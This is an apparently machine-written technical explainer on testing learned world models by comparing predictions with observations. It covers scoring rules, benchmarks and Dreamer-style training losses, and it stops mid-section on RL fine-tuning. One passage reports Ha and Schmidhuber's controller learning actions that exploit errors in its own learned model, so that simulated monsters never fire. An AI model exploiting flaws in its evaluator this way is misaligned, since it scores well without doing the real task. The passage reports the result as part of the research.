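# Predictive accuracy as a test of the world models that agents learn

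## What a learned world model is and what it means to test one

A world model is a learned predictor of what an environment will do next, given the current situation and the agent's action. Game-playing programs, robots and software agents use world models to compare the predicted results of several actions before choosing one to perform. A wrong prediction can lead the agent to choose a bad action, so the agent needs a way to check the model. The usual way is to compare the model's predictions with what the agent observes after acting.

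The term also has looser uses. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey preprint that has not been peer reviewed, notes that vision researchers may judge a world model by how good its generated frames look, whereas people in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) ask whether it improves performance on a task. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that distinguish a world model from other predictors: it takes the agent's action as an input, it can predict many steps ahead by using its own predictions as input, and something downstream uses its predictions to make decisions. An ordinary weather forecast lacks the first property because it doesn't take anyone's action as an input.

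### Terms and notation

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out at length. The environment is whatever the agent acts on. At each time step it is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and pays out a reward r, a number that measures how good the step was for the task. A transition is the record of one such step: the state before, the action, the state after, and usually the reward. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. Its return is the total reward from some moment onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

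G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

The true dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability that the environment moves to s′ after action a in state s. The agent does not know P, so it learns a world model, P̂(s′ | s, a), from recorded transitions. Many world models also predict the reward. A planner uses P̂ to search over possible action sequences and picks one, normally the one with the highest predicted return. To look more than one step ahead, the planner needs a rollout, a multi-step prediction in which the model takes its own earlier predictions as input.

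Often the agent sees only an observation o, which may leave out part of the state. Murphy's example is an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it, so the same image of a door could come from many different places. The model then has to predict from the history of observations and actions, and comparing its predictions with the outcome tests it only on the part of the world that the agent can see.

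### One turn of the loop

An agent moves on a grid five cells wide and three high. It starts at the left end of the middle row, and the goal, worth a reward of 1, is at the right end of the same row. Its four actions are up, down, left and right. A move off the grid leaves the agent where it was. The centre cell is a barrier, but the agent does not know this.

The agent first wanders at random and records 40 transitions, never getting beyond the two left-hand columns. It sets aside 10 of them as held-out data, which are recorded transitions that play no part in building or repairing the model, and fits P̂ to the other 30. The simplest rule that fits those 30 is that every action moves the agent one cell in the direction named, except at the outer edge. The agent then uses P̂ to predict the 10 held-out transitions and gets them all right.

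Under P̂, the agent's best plan is to go right four times, which reaches the goal on the fourth step for a predicted return of 0.9³ = 0.729 with γ = 0.9. The first step goes as predicted. On the second, P̂ predicts that the agent will move to the centre cell, but the agent observes that it has not moved. If it ignores the mismatch, it pushes against the barrier until the plan runs out and gets a return of 0. If it uses the mismatch, it adds the new transition to the record, refits the model and plans a way round through cells it has never visited.

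Nothing was wrong with the test itself, and all ten predictions were correct. But a second model, identical except for a barrier in the centre, would also have scored ten out of ten, and no transition in the agent's record could distinguish the two.

### From tables to networks, programs and text

Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, runs nearly this loop. His *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a version in which the world model is a table of what followed each action in each state. After every real step, the agent takes k imaginary steps using the table and learns from them as it does from real ones. When Sutton tested this in a six-by-nine-cell maze, the agent with k = 100 had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip to the goal. It took far longer with k = 0, which is plain trial and error.

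Sutton then changed the maze while the agents were running. In one experiment, he blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. One of three Dyna variants received almost no reward from then on, while the other two reliably found the detour after about 800 steps. In the other experiment, he left the long path alone and opened a shortcut beside it. Only one variant found the shortcut, the one with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. This second result is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on comparing predictions with observations, because every prediction along the old path was still correct. The two variants that stayed on that path met no errors that could have shown their tables were out of date. Sutton did not expect the tables to be right. The abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes planning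 with "ofttimes incorrect world models".

A table needs one entry for every state and action, which rules out camera images and most other inputs of interest. In most current work, P̂ takes one of three other forms.

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) popularized world models built from neural networks that predict in a compressed space, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reads the paper as an explicit homage to an architecture Schmidhuber published in 1990. Their agent has three parts. One network, V, compresses each video frame into a short code, which is 32 numbers long in a car-racing game. A second network, M, takes that code, the action and a running memory, and outputs a probability distribution over the next code. A very small controller, C, with 867 adjustable numbers in the racing game, chooses the actions. An average of 900 points counts as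 solving that game, and the controller averaged 632 with V alone and 906 with M's memory added. For a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained C entirely inside M's predictions, which they call the "dream". They then moved C to the real game, where it survived for an average of 1,092 time steps at the best setting, above the 750 required.

The later Dreamer systems train the compression and the prediction together. *DreamTest* (2026) describes a core design in which one part of the network infers a compressed state from each real observation, and a second part learns to predict that state without seeing the observation. After training, the second part can run alone. Much of the comparison between prediction and outcome is therefore between compressed states, and it cannot detect errors in anything the compression dropped. Some systems produce no predicted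 observation to compare with a real one. MuZero, which plays chess and Go at superhuman level, predicts only rewards, values and good moves, as Zidan and colleagues point out.

**Programs.** A language model writes P̂ as a function in ordinary source code, usually Python, that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. *Code World Model* (2026) traces the approach to WorldCoder, in which a language-model agent writes such a program and refines it by interacting with the environment. A person can read the program, run it, and change one rule without touching the others. When the program fails on a transition, the error is usually easy to see because the predicted grid or game board differs from the recorded one in particular cells. The term "code world model" can refer to such a program, but some researchers also use it for a language model that has learned to predict what code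 will do when it runs, and a model of that kind belongs to the next form.

**Language models that predict text.** The language model can also serve as P̂ itself. It reads a description of the current state and a proposed action, then writes what comes next, such as a terminal's output, a web page or a user's reply. In their survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish models that write the complete next state from models that write only the change. Writing only the change suits the web, where a page can run to thousands of tokens (word fragments) and a click alters a handful of elements. On structured text games such as ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, they report about 99% accuracy for single-step prediction of the complete state. This accuracy is partly due to the setting, because the next state in such games is compact and well defined. Li and colleagues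 stress that open text rarely has a single right next state, so somebody has to decide whether a differently worded prediction counts as correct.

### Three uses of the same comparison

Comparing a prediction with an observation sounds like one activity, but agents do it for different reasons and at different times.

The first use is as a training objective. The comparison measures the model's prediction error, and a fitting procedure changes the model to reduce it. For a neural network, the procedure makes millions of small adjustments, while for a program, a language model may rewrite a function until the mismatches are gone. Because the model has been fitted to these particular transitions, a good score on them is weak evidence that it will predict others well.

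An acceptance check comes later, after the model is built. The model must meet some standard before the agent is allowed to plan with it. In the grid example, the check was whether the model could predict the ten held-out transitions, and the standard was presumably getting all ten right.

During use, the comparison can serve as an alarm. After each action, the agent compares what it sees with what P̂ predicted, and stops or replans if they differ. This tests the model on exactly the steps the agent takes, which no earlier check is guaranteed to do. But the agent detects an error only after it has acted. The grid agent wasted only one move at the barrier, but a similar error could seriously damage a robot.

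A single system can contain all three. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A coding agent writes a Python model of the game and edits it as observations come in. A verifier checks whether the program reproduces the recorded observations (replay verification). A separate plan executor then plays the planned moves in the real game, compares each predicted frame with the observed one, and halts at the first difference. Because the verifier uses the same record that the coding agent used to write the program, the acceptance check adds little beyond the training objective. The plan executor tests the model on new transitions.

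Systems differ in what they do after an alarm. Chu and colleagues call their highest level of capability the "evolver" and reserve it for systems that revise their own model when new evidence contradicts its predictions. Such a system adds the mismatch to its record and trains on it, as happened in the grid.

### Which situations the score is about

A prediction score is an average, and an average depends on what goes into it. Murphy makes this explicit by defining a model's loss relative to a distribution μ over pairs of states and actions. Stripped of the particular error measure, the definition is

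error(P̂, μ) = the average, over pairs (s, a) drawn from μ, of the distance between P(· | s, a) and P̂(· | s, a).

The same P̂ can have a tiny error under one μ and a huge one under another. For an agent that plans, at least three choices of μ matter: the situations it fitted the model to, the situations it held out, and the situations its planner will reach. Held-out transitions typically come from the same wandering as the fitted ones, and in the grid example both sets lay in the two left-hand columns. Only the first of the four steps in the agent's plan matched a transition in the record.

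The planner helps create the gap between held-out and planned situations because it uses P̂ to choose where to go. In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments with the fireball game, the controller learned to move so that the monsters in the dream never fired, or so that fireballs vanished as they formed. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. They explain that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

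They also varied how much randomness M put into the dream, which they could change after training. At the lowest setting, the dream monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Controllers trained there survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps inside the dream but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 steps that a player moving at random survived. More randomness made the dream harder and, up to a point, produced controllers that did better in the real game. This result comes from one game and one architecture, at an extreme, nearly deterministic setting, but the controller's score inside the model did not show that it would do badly in the real game.

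*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* distinguishes model loss from model error. Model loss is the criterion used to train the model. Model error is the gap between the model and the true environment, judged by its effect on planning. The grid agent measured something close to model loss and acted as though it had measured model error. Every agent that plans with a learned model has to make a similar inference, so we need to know when a good score justifies it and what the score lets the agent conclude about untested predictions and the plans that rest on them.

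## How a prediction is scored against an observation

Murphy's definition of error does not specify how to measure the distance between a prediction and what happened. The choice of measure depends largely on whether the model outputs a single next state or a probability for every possible next state.

### Three error measures

Exact match is the strictest measure. A prediction scores 1 if every part of it equals the recorded observation and 0 otherwise, and the model's score over n transitions is the average:

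exact match = (1/n) Σ 1[ôᵢ = oᵢ]

where ôᵢ is the predicted observation and oᵢ the recorded one. This suits programs that predict grids or game boards, where it is obvious what "equal" means.

For quantities such as positions and joint angles, a near miss should count for more than a wild one, and researchers usually use squared error:

squared error = (1/n) Σ ‖ŝᵢ − sᵢ‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences over all the numbers in the state. Squared error behaves oddly when the outcome is random. Suppose a ghost in a maze moves one cell left or one cell right with equal chances. Predicting "left" gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Predicting that the ghost stays put gives an error of 1 every time, so it scores best, although staying put is the one thing the ghost never does.

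Log loss avoids this by scoring probabilities:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ ln P̂(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

Log loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.693 nats for 0.5, 4.6 nats for 0.01, and infinite for 0. A deterministic program gives probability 1 to one outcome and 0 to all others, so a single wrong prediction makes its log loss infinite. Exact match is therefore a more useful score for such programs.

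Log loss has another attraction. Suppose an event has true probability p and the model reports q. The expected log loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability, and any exaggeration or hedging makes the score worse. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Squared error applied to a probability (the Brier score) is also proper, because its expected value works out as p(1 − p) + (p − q)². Absolute error is not. If p is 0.7, a model that reports 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while one that reports certainty gets 0.30. Training on absolute error would therefore teach the model to be overconfident.

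### The noise floor

Take a door that opens on 70% of attempts, at random. Three models that all expect it to open would score as follows.

| Probability given to the door opening | Accuracy | Log loss (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 70% | 0.685 | 0.246 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 1.389 | 0.294 |

The middle model predicts the correct probability that the door is open, but it still has an accuracy of 70% and a log loss of 0.611. No model can do better in the long run, so these values are the noise floor. All three models have the same accuracy, even though a planner that trusted the third would treat a 30% risk of a closed door as a 1% risk.

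A correct model can still have a nonzero error when outcomes are partly random. The model should be judged by how far its error exceeds the minimum that this randomness makes unavoidable, but the agent rarely knows that minimum. In a simulator, it can estimate the minimum by returning to the same state, repeating the action many times and measuring how much the outcomes vary. A robot in a kitchen usually can't do this, so it can't tell from the error alone whether its model is poor or the outcomes are noisy.

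Deterministic software also has a minimum prediction error if the observation depends on information the model doesn't have. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that simulate software environments, gives the example of a timestamp that the system clock generates at execution. Under exact match, one such field would make every prediction of the whole response fail.

In a partly random world, a measure of accuracy has to allow for more than one possible next state. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *One Life to Learn*, used a version of the survival game Crafter in which zombies and cows move partly at random. Their system, OneLife, builds a world model from many small probabilistic rules in Python and weights the rules by log loss. They tested it on state ranking and state fidelity. For state ranking, they mixed the true next state with between 6 and 10 altered copies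 that break the game's rules, such as one in which the player crafts a pickaxe without the materials. The model should give the true state the highest probability. If the true state has rank rᵢ on transition i, the mean reciprocal rank over n transitions is (1/n) Σ 1/rᵢ, which is 1 for a perfect model. For state fidelity, they had the model generate a next state and counted the edits needed to turn it into the true one.

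| Model | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's rules, weighted by an earlier method | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife's rules, unweighted | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

The two measures give conflicting results. WorldCoder's predictions needed less than a quarter as many edits as the random model's, yet it never ranked the true state first. OneLife's weights improved its ranking but made its edit count slightly worse. Even OneLife ranked the true state first on fewer than 20% of transitions, while picking at random among the 7 to 11 candidates would succeed on 9% to 14%. Ranking scores also depend on which altered copies are among the candidates, since a model can rank every illegal state last and still be badly wrong about which legal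 states are likely.

### When most of the world stays the same

The edit counts are low partly because a Crafter state has more than 100 values and few of them change in one step. Khan and colleagues point out that a model quickly accumulates edits if it changes things that should have stayed the same. They did not include a model that always predicts no change, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement over random came from learning to leave things unchanged.

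Suppose a screen has 64 by 64 cells, and 4 of them change at each step. A model that always predicts "no change" gets 4,092 of the 4,096 cells right, or 99.9%, even though it has learned nothing about what actions do. Its score is high because most cells stay the same. Exact match gives this model 0 on every frame, but it is so strict that it also gives 0 for a frame in which a model predicts 4,095 cells correctly.

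Some benchmarks therefore score the changed cells separately. *Grid-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on predicting how grid worlds evolve, reports exact match, accuracy over all cells, and accuracy over only the cells that changed. Accuracy over changed cells can mislead on its own. On a black-and-white grid, a model that flipped every cell would get all the changed cells right and all the unchanged ones wrong.

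Dilution by objects that stay still can determine whether a result looks impressive. Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026), in *Modeling What Changes*, a preprint, trained a model to predict where objects go when something pushes them around a simulated table. It predicts which objects will move and copies the rest unchanged. Its overall error was 2.5 to 4.6 times lower than that of an ordinary neural network. But with five objects on the table, its error was 0.104, against 0.107 for a baseline that predicts no movement, and with eight objects both errors were 0.081. The researchers conclude that the advantage over the ordinary network came entirely from leaving the still objects unchanged. Without the baseline, the model would have seemed much better at predicting motion.

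An average can hide errors on rare events. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a language model predicted the responses of ScienceWorld, a text game set in a science lab. It got 84–86% of the observations exactly right, but predicted only 73–75% of the steps that ended an episode. An agent that doesn't know an action will end the game can lose its progress. Rarity alone doesn't explain the gap, since the model detected 99% of the commands that the game would reject. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of outcome that matters to the agent would make such gaps visible.

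### Scoring text

Predictions written as sentences can be scored with Token F1, which counts shared words. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the predicted words that occur in the observation, and recall R is the share of the observed words that occur in the prediction. The prediction "The drawer is open" scores 0.75 against the observation "The drawer is closed", even though it gets the only important word wrong.

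Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026), in *GLOBEBENCH*, a preprint from the company Patronus AI, tried to score the state that the text describes. Their benchmark has 1,632 items from code, business software, games, maths and science, and dialogue. For each item, a language model receives the history of an interaction and one final action, and must predict the environment's response. The researchers obtained the correct responses by running the actions in real software or in simulators with fixed rules. Automatic checks identify the clear matches and mismatches, and a second language model judges the rest. On 130 borderline examples, the second model's verdict matched the reference verdict 79.2% of the time, so its errors add some noise to the scores.

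GPT-6 Astra did best of the 20 models, with 49.57% of items right, and 631 items were not solved by any model. Scoring is still all-or-nothing, so one wrong value fails a whole response, and some responses hold dozens of values. In one, GPT-5.5 gave an account balance of −95 instead of −94, which also made the total wrong. The response failed, although its other 88 fields were correct. A model that got each of 90 values right 99% of the time, independently, would get only about 40% of such responses entirely right.

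Success rates varied widely by kind of item. The 20 models succeeded on 43.49% of items where the action changes nothing, about 27% where it changes only the things it names, and 5.10% where it also changes other things. In one game, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the player would craft a charge, but the player had already used up a crafting quota set eleven turns earlier.

A breakdown of scores by outcome is informative only if the groups are otherwise alike. Saban and colleagues' own analysis gives little support for reading the 5.10% as proof that models can't follow side effects. Nearly all the side-effect items are long, artificial audits that require tracking hidden values over hundreds of turns. Five of the item-generating programs produced both side-effect and no-change items, and within those programs the models scored about 12 percentage points higher on the side-effect items, though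 the comparison covers only 71 items. The models also scored higher on failed actions (53.16%) than on successful ones (16.16%), but most of that gap came from the mix of items, because almost all the failures were short questions about actions that change nothing. Among items from the same generating program, the gap shrank to 4.57 percentage points.

### One step at a time or many

GlobeBench tests a single step after a true history. A planner needs several, and on later steps the model has only its own predictions to go on. Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchWorld*, a preprint, scored their models both ways. PatchWorld has a language model write a Python program for each of seven text environments, including a maze, a web shop and the word game Wordle. The observations leave out part of the state, so the program keeps a belief, which is its running estimate of what it can't see.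 For each action, it updates the belief, writes out the observation it expects, and then corrects the belief. The two ways of scoring differ only in what it uses for the correction:

one step at a time: next belief = correct(updated belief, recorded observation)

rollout: next belief = correct(updated belief, predicted observation)

Mistakes carry over to later steps in the second mode but not in the first, where the program is corrected from the record after each mistake. PatchWorld-Residual, the variant with the best predictions, had a Token F1 of 0.69 on the first step of a rollout and 0.58 on the fifth.

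One-step and multi-step scores can also rank models differently. In BabyAI, a set of grid-navigation tasks, the simpler variant of PatchWorld beat WorldCoder on the first step, 0.83 to 0.78, but trailed it by the fifth, 0.63 to 0.74. All these rollouts followed the recorded actions, so they don't test the models on the actions a planner would prefer.

A second reason to look beyond one step is that a language model can predict the right observation while getting the underlying state wrong, as *EnvSimBench* describes. The agent sees no mismatch on that step, and the error may show up only when a later action depends on the incorrect part of the state.

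Rollout scores are harder to interpret when the world is random. Suppose an agent tries the door from the earlier example five times. A perfect model's best guess at the whole sequence of outcomes will be right only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), even though the same model scores 70% when scored one step at a time. A rollout score can therefore fall partly because chance builds up over the steps, and comparing a single predicted sequence with a single recorded one doesn't separate this effect from the model's own errors.

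### Predictions that the model declines to make

A model may make no prediction for some transitions. A program can lack a rule for them, and a language model can output a refusal or "I don't know". Coverage is the share of transitions for which the model makes a prediction. Accuracy on those transitions means little without coverage, because a model can raise its accuracy by predicting only the easy cases.

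A model's score can depend heavily on how missing predictions are counted. PatchWorld-Residual has a program and a lookup table of observations that always followed a particular observation and action in the training data. Bai and colleagues tested the table alone on held-out data. In the six environments where it found any matches, its predictions had a Token F1 of 0.94 or higher, far above the average score of any complete model they tested on those environments. But the table had a prediction for only 33% of transitions, and when they counted the missing predictions as zero, its score fell to 0.32.

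Counting every missing answer as a failure lowers a model's score even when it refuses for reasons unrelated to prediction. On GlobeBench, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 430 of 1,632 items, or 26%, after refusing 675 of them, nearly all because of safeguards against cyber misuse. It passed 45% of the items it did not refuse. Neither percentage can be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's 49.57%, because the first counts refusals as failed predictions and the second covers a different and possibly easier set of items. A fair comparison would score both models on the items they both answered and report the number of those items.

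GPT-6 Sol's behaviour was closer to real abstention. It declined 285 of 357 long audits, telling the user in one case that it couldn't compute the values reliably. GlobeBench scores this zero, the same as a confident wrong answer, but the admission is much more useful to an agent, which could then check for itself or avoid the action. A scoring rule could reward abstention by giving a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller penalty c for declining. The model then scores best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. The right value of c depends on how much a wrong prediction would harm the agent.

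### Scoring before learning

An agent that learns as it acts has no natural division between training and held-out data. It can still test itself fairly if it predicts each outcome first, scores the prediction, and only then learns from the outcome. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed this approach in 1984 and called it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". The score after T steps is

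prequential loss = Σₜ loss(P̂ₜ, outcome at step t)

where P̂ₜ is the model as it stood before it saw that outcome. Fit in hindsight replaces every P̂ₜ with the final model, which has already learned from all the outcomes it is scored on.

Scoring a model in hindsight can give a different result from scoring its predictions as they were made. Suppose the agent tries the door ten times and it opens seven times. In hindsight, the best-fitting probability is 0.7, with a total log loss of 6.11 nats, which beats the 6.93 nats of a model that always predicts 0.5. But the agent didn't know the 0.7 when it started. Suppose it began at 0.5 and, after seeing k openings in n attempts, gave the next one a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Its prequential total would be 7.19 nats, whatever the order of the outcomes. That is worse than always predicting 0.5, so by this score ten attempts have not yet shown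 that learning about the door helped.

Scoring a model on data it has already been fitted to can overstate its predictive accuracy, especially if the model is flexible. In a deterministic world, a table that stores every transition fits the past perfectly, but prequential scoring counts an error each time a transition is new. Similarly, once the grid agent at the barrier refits its model, the model accounts for the failed move, but the prequential record still includes the original error.

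A prequential score includes mistakes by early, poorly trained versions of the model, so a recent stretch of the record is usually a better guide to the current version. The score also covers only situations that the agent entered.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, a preprint, apply a similar discipline to individual rules. Their agent writes hypotheses of the form "if condition C holds, doing A produces Y". Before it runs an experiment, it fixes which results would support the hypothesis and which would count against it. The surprise that prompted a hypothesis is never enough for the agent to accept it; further tests and other episodes must also support it. If C did not hold or the result is unclear, the test counts neither for nor against the hypothesis. This is a form of abstention, so the number of inconclusive tests should be reported alongside the number of successes.

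### Error in a model's own internal space

For a neural model that predicts compressed states, one possible measure of error is ‖ẑ′ − z′‖², where z′ is the code for the actual next observation and ẑ′ is the predicted code. This can be a useful training signal, but the errors of two such models are not comparable, because each model encodes observations in its own way.

Two models' errors can differ simply because their codes differ in scale. If one model's codes and predictions are the same as another's but divided by 10, its squared error will be 100 times smaller even though it predicts the same things. Dividing each model's codes and predictions by the typical size of its codes fixes that, but it doesn't fix differences in content. A model that leaves moving objects out of its codes doesn't have to predict them. In the extreme case, a model gives every observation the same code and has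 an error of zero.

Even within one model, prediction error can depend on things that have little to do with the events shown. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tested V-JEPA2-L, a video model that predicts its own compressed representation of the hidden parts of a clip, on 192 videos of simulated physical events. Clips frozen on a single frame had a higher average error than the originals, even though a still image should be trivial to predict. Shifting the colours of a whole clip or darkening it lowered the error, although neither changes the physics. However, the model's encoder processed the whole clip before any of it was hidden, so information about the hidden frames could reach the predictor.

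To compare two models of this kind, researchers need to translate both sets of predictions into quantities defined independently of both models. Khan and colleagues do something similar for their symbolic models, using a fixed function that extracts named values, such as the player's position and inventory, from any game state. A neural model would need a decoder to produce those values from its codes, and a weak decoder could lower a good model's score.

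## Training a world model on its prediction error

Gradient descent makes the small adjustments that fit a neural network to its data. It calculates how the loss responds to a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers (its parameters), then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Program models have no such gradients, so a language model has to rewrite their code instead. Researchers can train neural models on several signals, and each tends to produce a different kind of error.

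### Maximum likelihood

The standard method is to choose the parameters that make the recorded transitions as probable as possible:

maximize Σ ln P̂(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

This is the same as minimizing log loss. For the door that opens on 70% of attempts, suppose the model has a single parameter θ and predicts an opening with probability q = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The slope of the log loss with respect to θ is q − 1 when the door opens and q when it stays shut. Training therefore raises θ in proportion to 1 − q after each opening and lowers it in proportion to q after each failure. The average change is zero when 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, which gives the true probability, q = 0.7, as a proper scoring rule should.

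Squared error is a special case of log loss. If the model predicts a bell curve of fixed width around a single next state, its log loss is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. Such a model learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is why it predicts that the ghost in the maze stays put.

When the observation is text, the model predicts it one token at a time, and the loss is the sum of −ln p(token) over the tokens. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* trains its world model this way. During training, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, so it is not trained to continue from its own mistakes. Every token also has equal weight, so when little of a long page changes, most terms in the loss measure how well the model copies unchanged text.

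### The loss of a latent model, term by term

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Its world model does four things at each time step t:

1. It updates a running memory, hₜ, from the previous memory, code and action.
2. It predicts a distribution p(zₜ | hₜ) over the next code before seeing the observation.
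3. It sees the observation xₜ, and an encoder produces a second distribution, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ).
4. From hₜ and a code drawn from q, it reconstructs the observation and predicts the reward rₜ and a flag cₜ for whether the episode continues.

The loss has three terms:

L = 1 · L_pred + 1 · L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | zₜ, hₜ) − ln p(rₜ | zₜ, hₜ) − ln p(cₜ | zₜ, hₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

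L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), which measures how far p's average log loss exceeds the minimum when codes are drawn from q. If q gives two possible codes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and p gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Gradient descent treats whatever is inside the stop-gradient, sg, as a constant. Minimizing L_dyn therefore moves the prediction toward the code, and minimizing L_rep moves the code toward the prediction.

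The first part of L_pred is not a forecasting error, because the encoder has already seen xₜ. It measures how much of the observation the decoder can recover from the code and the memory. The error in forecasting the code is in the divergence. Murphy gives a simplified loss with just these two parts, and their sum is tied to maximum likelihood by a standard inequality:

−ln p(xₜ | hₜ) ≤ average over q of [−ln p(xₜ | zₜ, hₜ)] + KL[q ‖ p]

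The left side is the log loss of the next observation given the history, so lowering the right side lowers an upper bound on that loss. For practical reasons, DreamerV3 adds weights and floors to its training loss, which therefore differs from this bound.

One reason is that the model can make its codes easy to predict by leaving information out of them. Hafner and colleagues limit this by giving L_rep a weight of only 0.1 and setting a floor of 1 nat on both divergence terms. Below the floor, both terms are constant and have zero gradient, so only L_pred still changes the model. According to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), the floor applies to the sum over all the variables in the code, so the whole code gets one free nat per step. Because of the floor, an L_dyn of 1 could mean a true divergence of 0.9 or 0.

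Earlier Dreamer versions needed a higher weight on L_rep for detailed 3D scenes, which required a stronger push towards simpler codes, than for games in which a single pixel can matter. Hafner and colleagues report that the floor and the small weight together let them use the same settings everywhere. They also mix 1% of a uniform distribution into both p and q to keep every code's probability above zero and prevent sudden jumps in the divergence.

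### When the target is the model's own encoding

*MuDreamer* (2024) explains that reconstruction forces information about the observation through the model's hidden state, including details irrelevant to the task, such as the pattern on a wall. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of models that drop the decoder, on the principle that a model need not produce realistic observations if its internal state holds the information needed for prediction and decisions.

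One way to do without a decoder is joint-embedding prediction. An encoder f turns each observation into a code, a predictor g predicts the next code, and the loss is the distance between the two:

loss = ‖g(f(oₜ), aₜ) − f(oₜ₊₁)‖²

Because f appears on both sides, training can lead the model to produce the same code for every input, which makes the error zero. Researchers call this problem collapse.

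Gradient descent can move towards collapse in small steps. Suppose the next observation is a fair coin flip, which the model encodes as +u for heads and −u for tails. The best prediction is 0, so the loss is u². Each step of gradient descent shrinks u towards 0, where the two codes are identical, so the model gradually loses the difference between heads and tails. That does no harm if the coin is irrelevant, but if it decides whether a door is locked, the planner needs the result. In a fully predictable world, a useful code can also reach a loss of zero, so the loss can't distinguish it from a constant code.

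The same pressure to shrink the codes exists in DreamerV3. It comes from L_rep, and DreamerV3 counteracts it with a small weight on that loss, a floor and a decoder. L_dyn can't shrink the codes because the stop-gradient holds them fixed.

Models without a decoder need some other safeguard. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* compares DreamerV3 with two variants, R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer, that align the model's latent states with encodings of observations instead of reconstructing the observations. It uses a redundancy-reduction loss known as Barlow, whose usual form is

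B = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, over a batch of examples, between the i-th number in one code and the j-th number in the other. The first sum is small only if matching numbers rise and fall together, which a constant can't do. The second sum, with weight λ, discourages several numbers from carrying the same information. A correlation needs at least two examples, and NE-Dreamer skips the alignment loss when it has fewer. Murphy mentions another replacement for the decoder, VICReg, which requires each number in the code to vary by a minimum amount.

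These safeguards prevent a constant code, but they don't ensure that the code contains the information needed for planning. A clock in the corner of the screen varies and is easy to predict, so a code that tracked little else could still greatly reduce the Barlow loss. Training the code to predict rewards and values instead, as MuZero does, favors information relevant to the task.

It is also hard to tell how much a loss contributes to an agent's results. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* notes that the three Dreamer variants it compares keep different auxiliary networks and scales, so the comparison tests whole designs rather than the loss alone.

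### Reinforcement learning on a prediction score

Maximum likelihood trains a model on the probability of each token, while researchers often judge it by a score for the finished prediction, such as exact match. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, train on the score directly. They start with a model that has already learned by maximum likelihood and have it write several predictions for the same recorded state and action. Each prediction ŝᵢ′ gets the reward

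Rᵢ = D(ŝᵢ′, s′)

where s′ is the recorded next state and D is the chosen measure, with its sign reversed if lower is better. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares the predictions within the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Training makes predictions with positive Aᵢ more probable and those with negative Aᵢ less probable, with limits on how far the model can move. If two of five predictions are right and the reward is 1 or 0, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so Aᵢ is +1.22 for each right answer and −0.82 for each wrong one. If all five are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model has no difference to learn from. Wu and colleagues faced this problem with text games, where their small language model (1.5 billion parameters) correctly predicted 0.08% of the transitions that changed the state. They first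 fine-tuned it on correct answers written by a larger model.

The text-game data has 76,369 transitions from 31 games, and the test uses 2,954 of them. The "detailed" reward below combines the model's accuracy on all properties, its accuracy on the properties that changed, and a bonus for a perfect answer.

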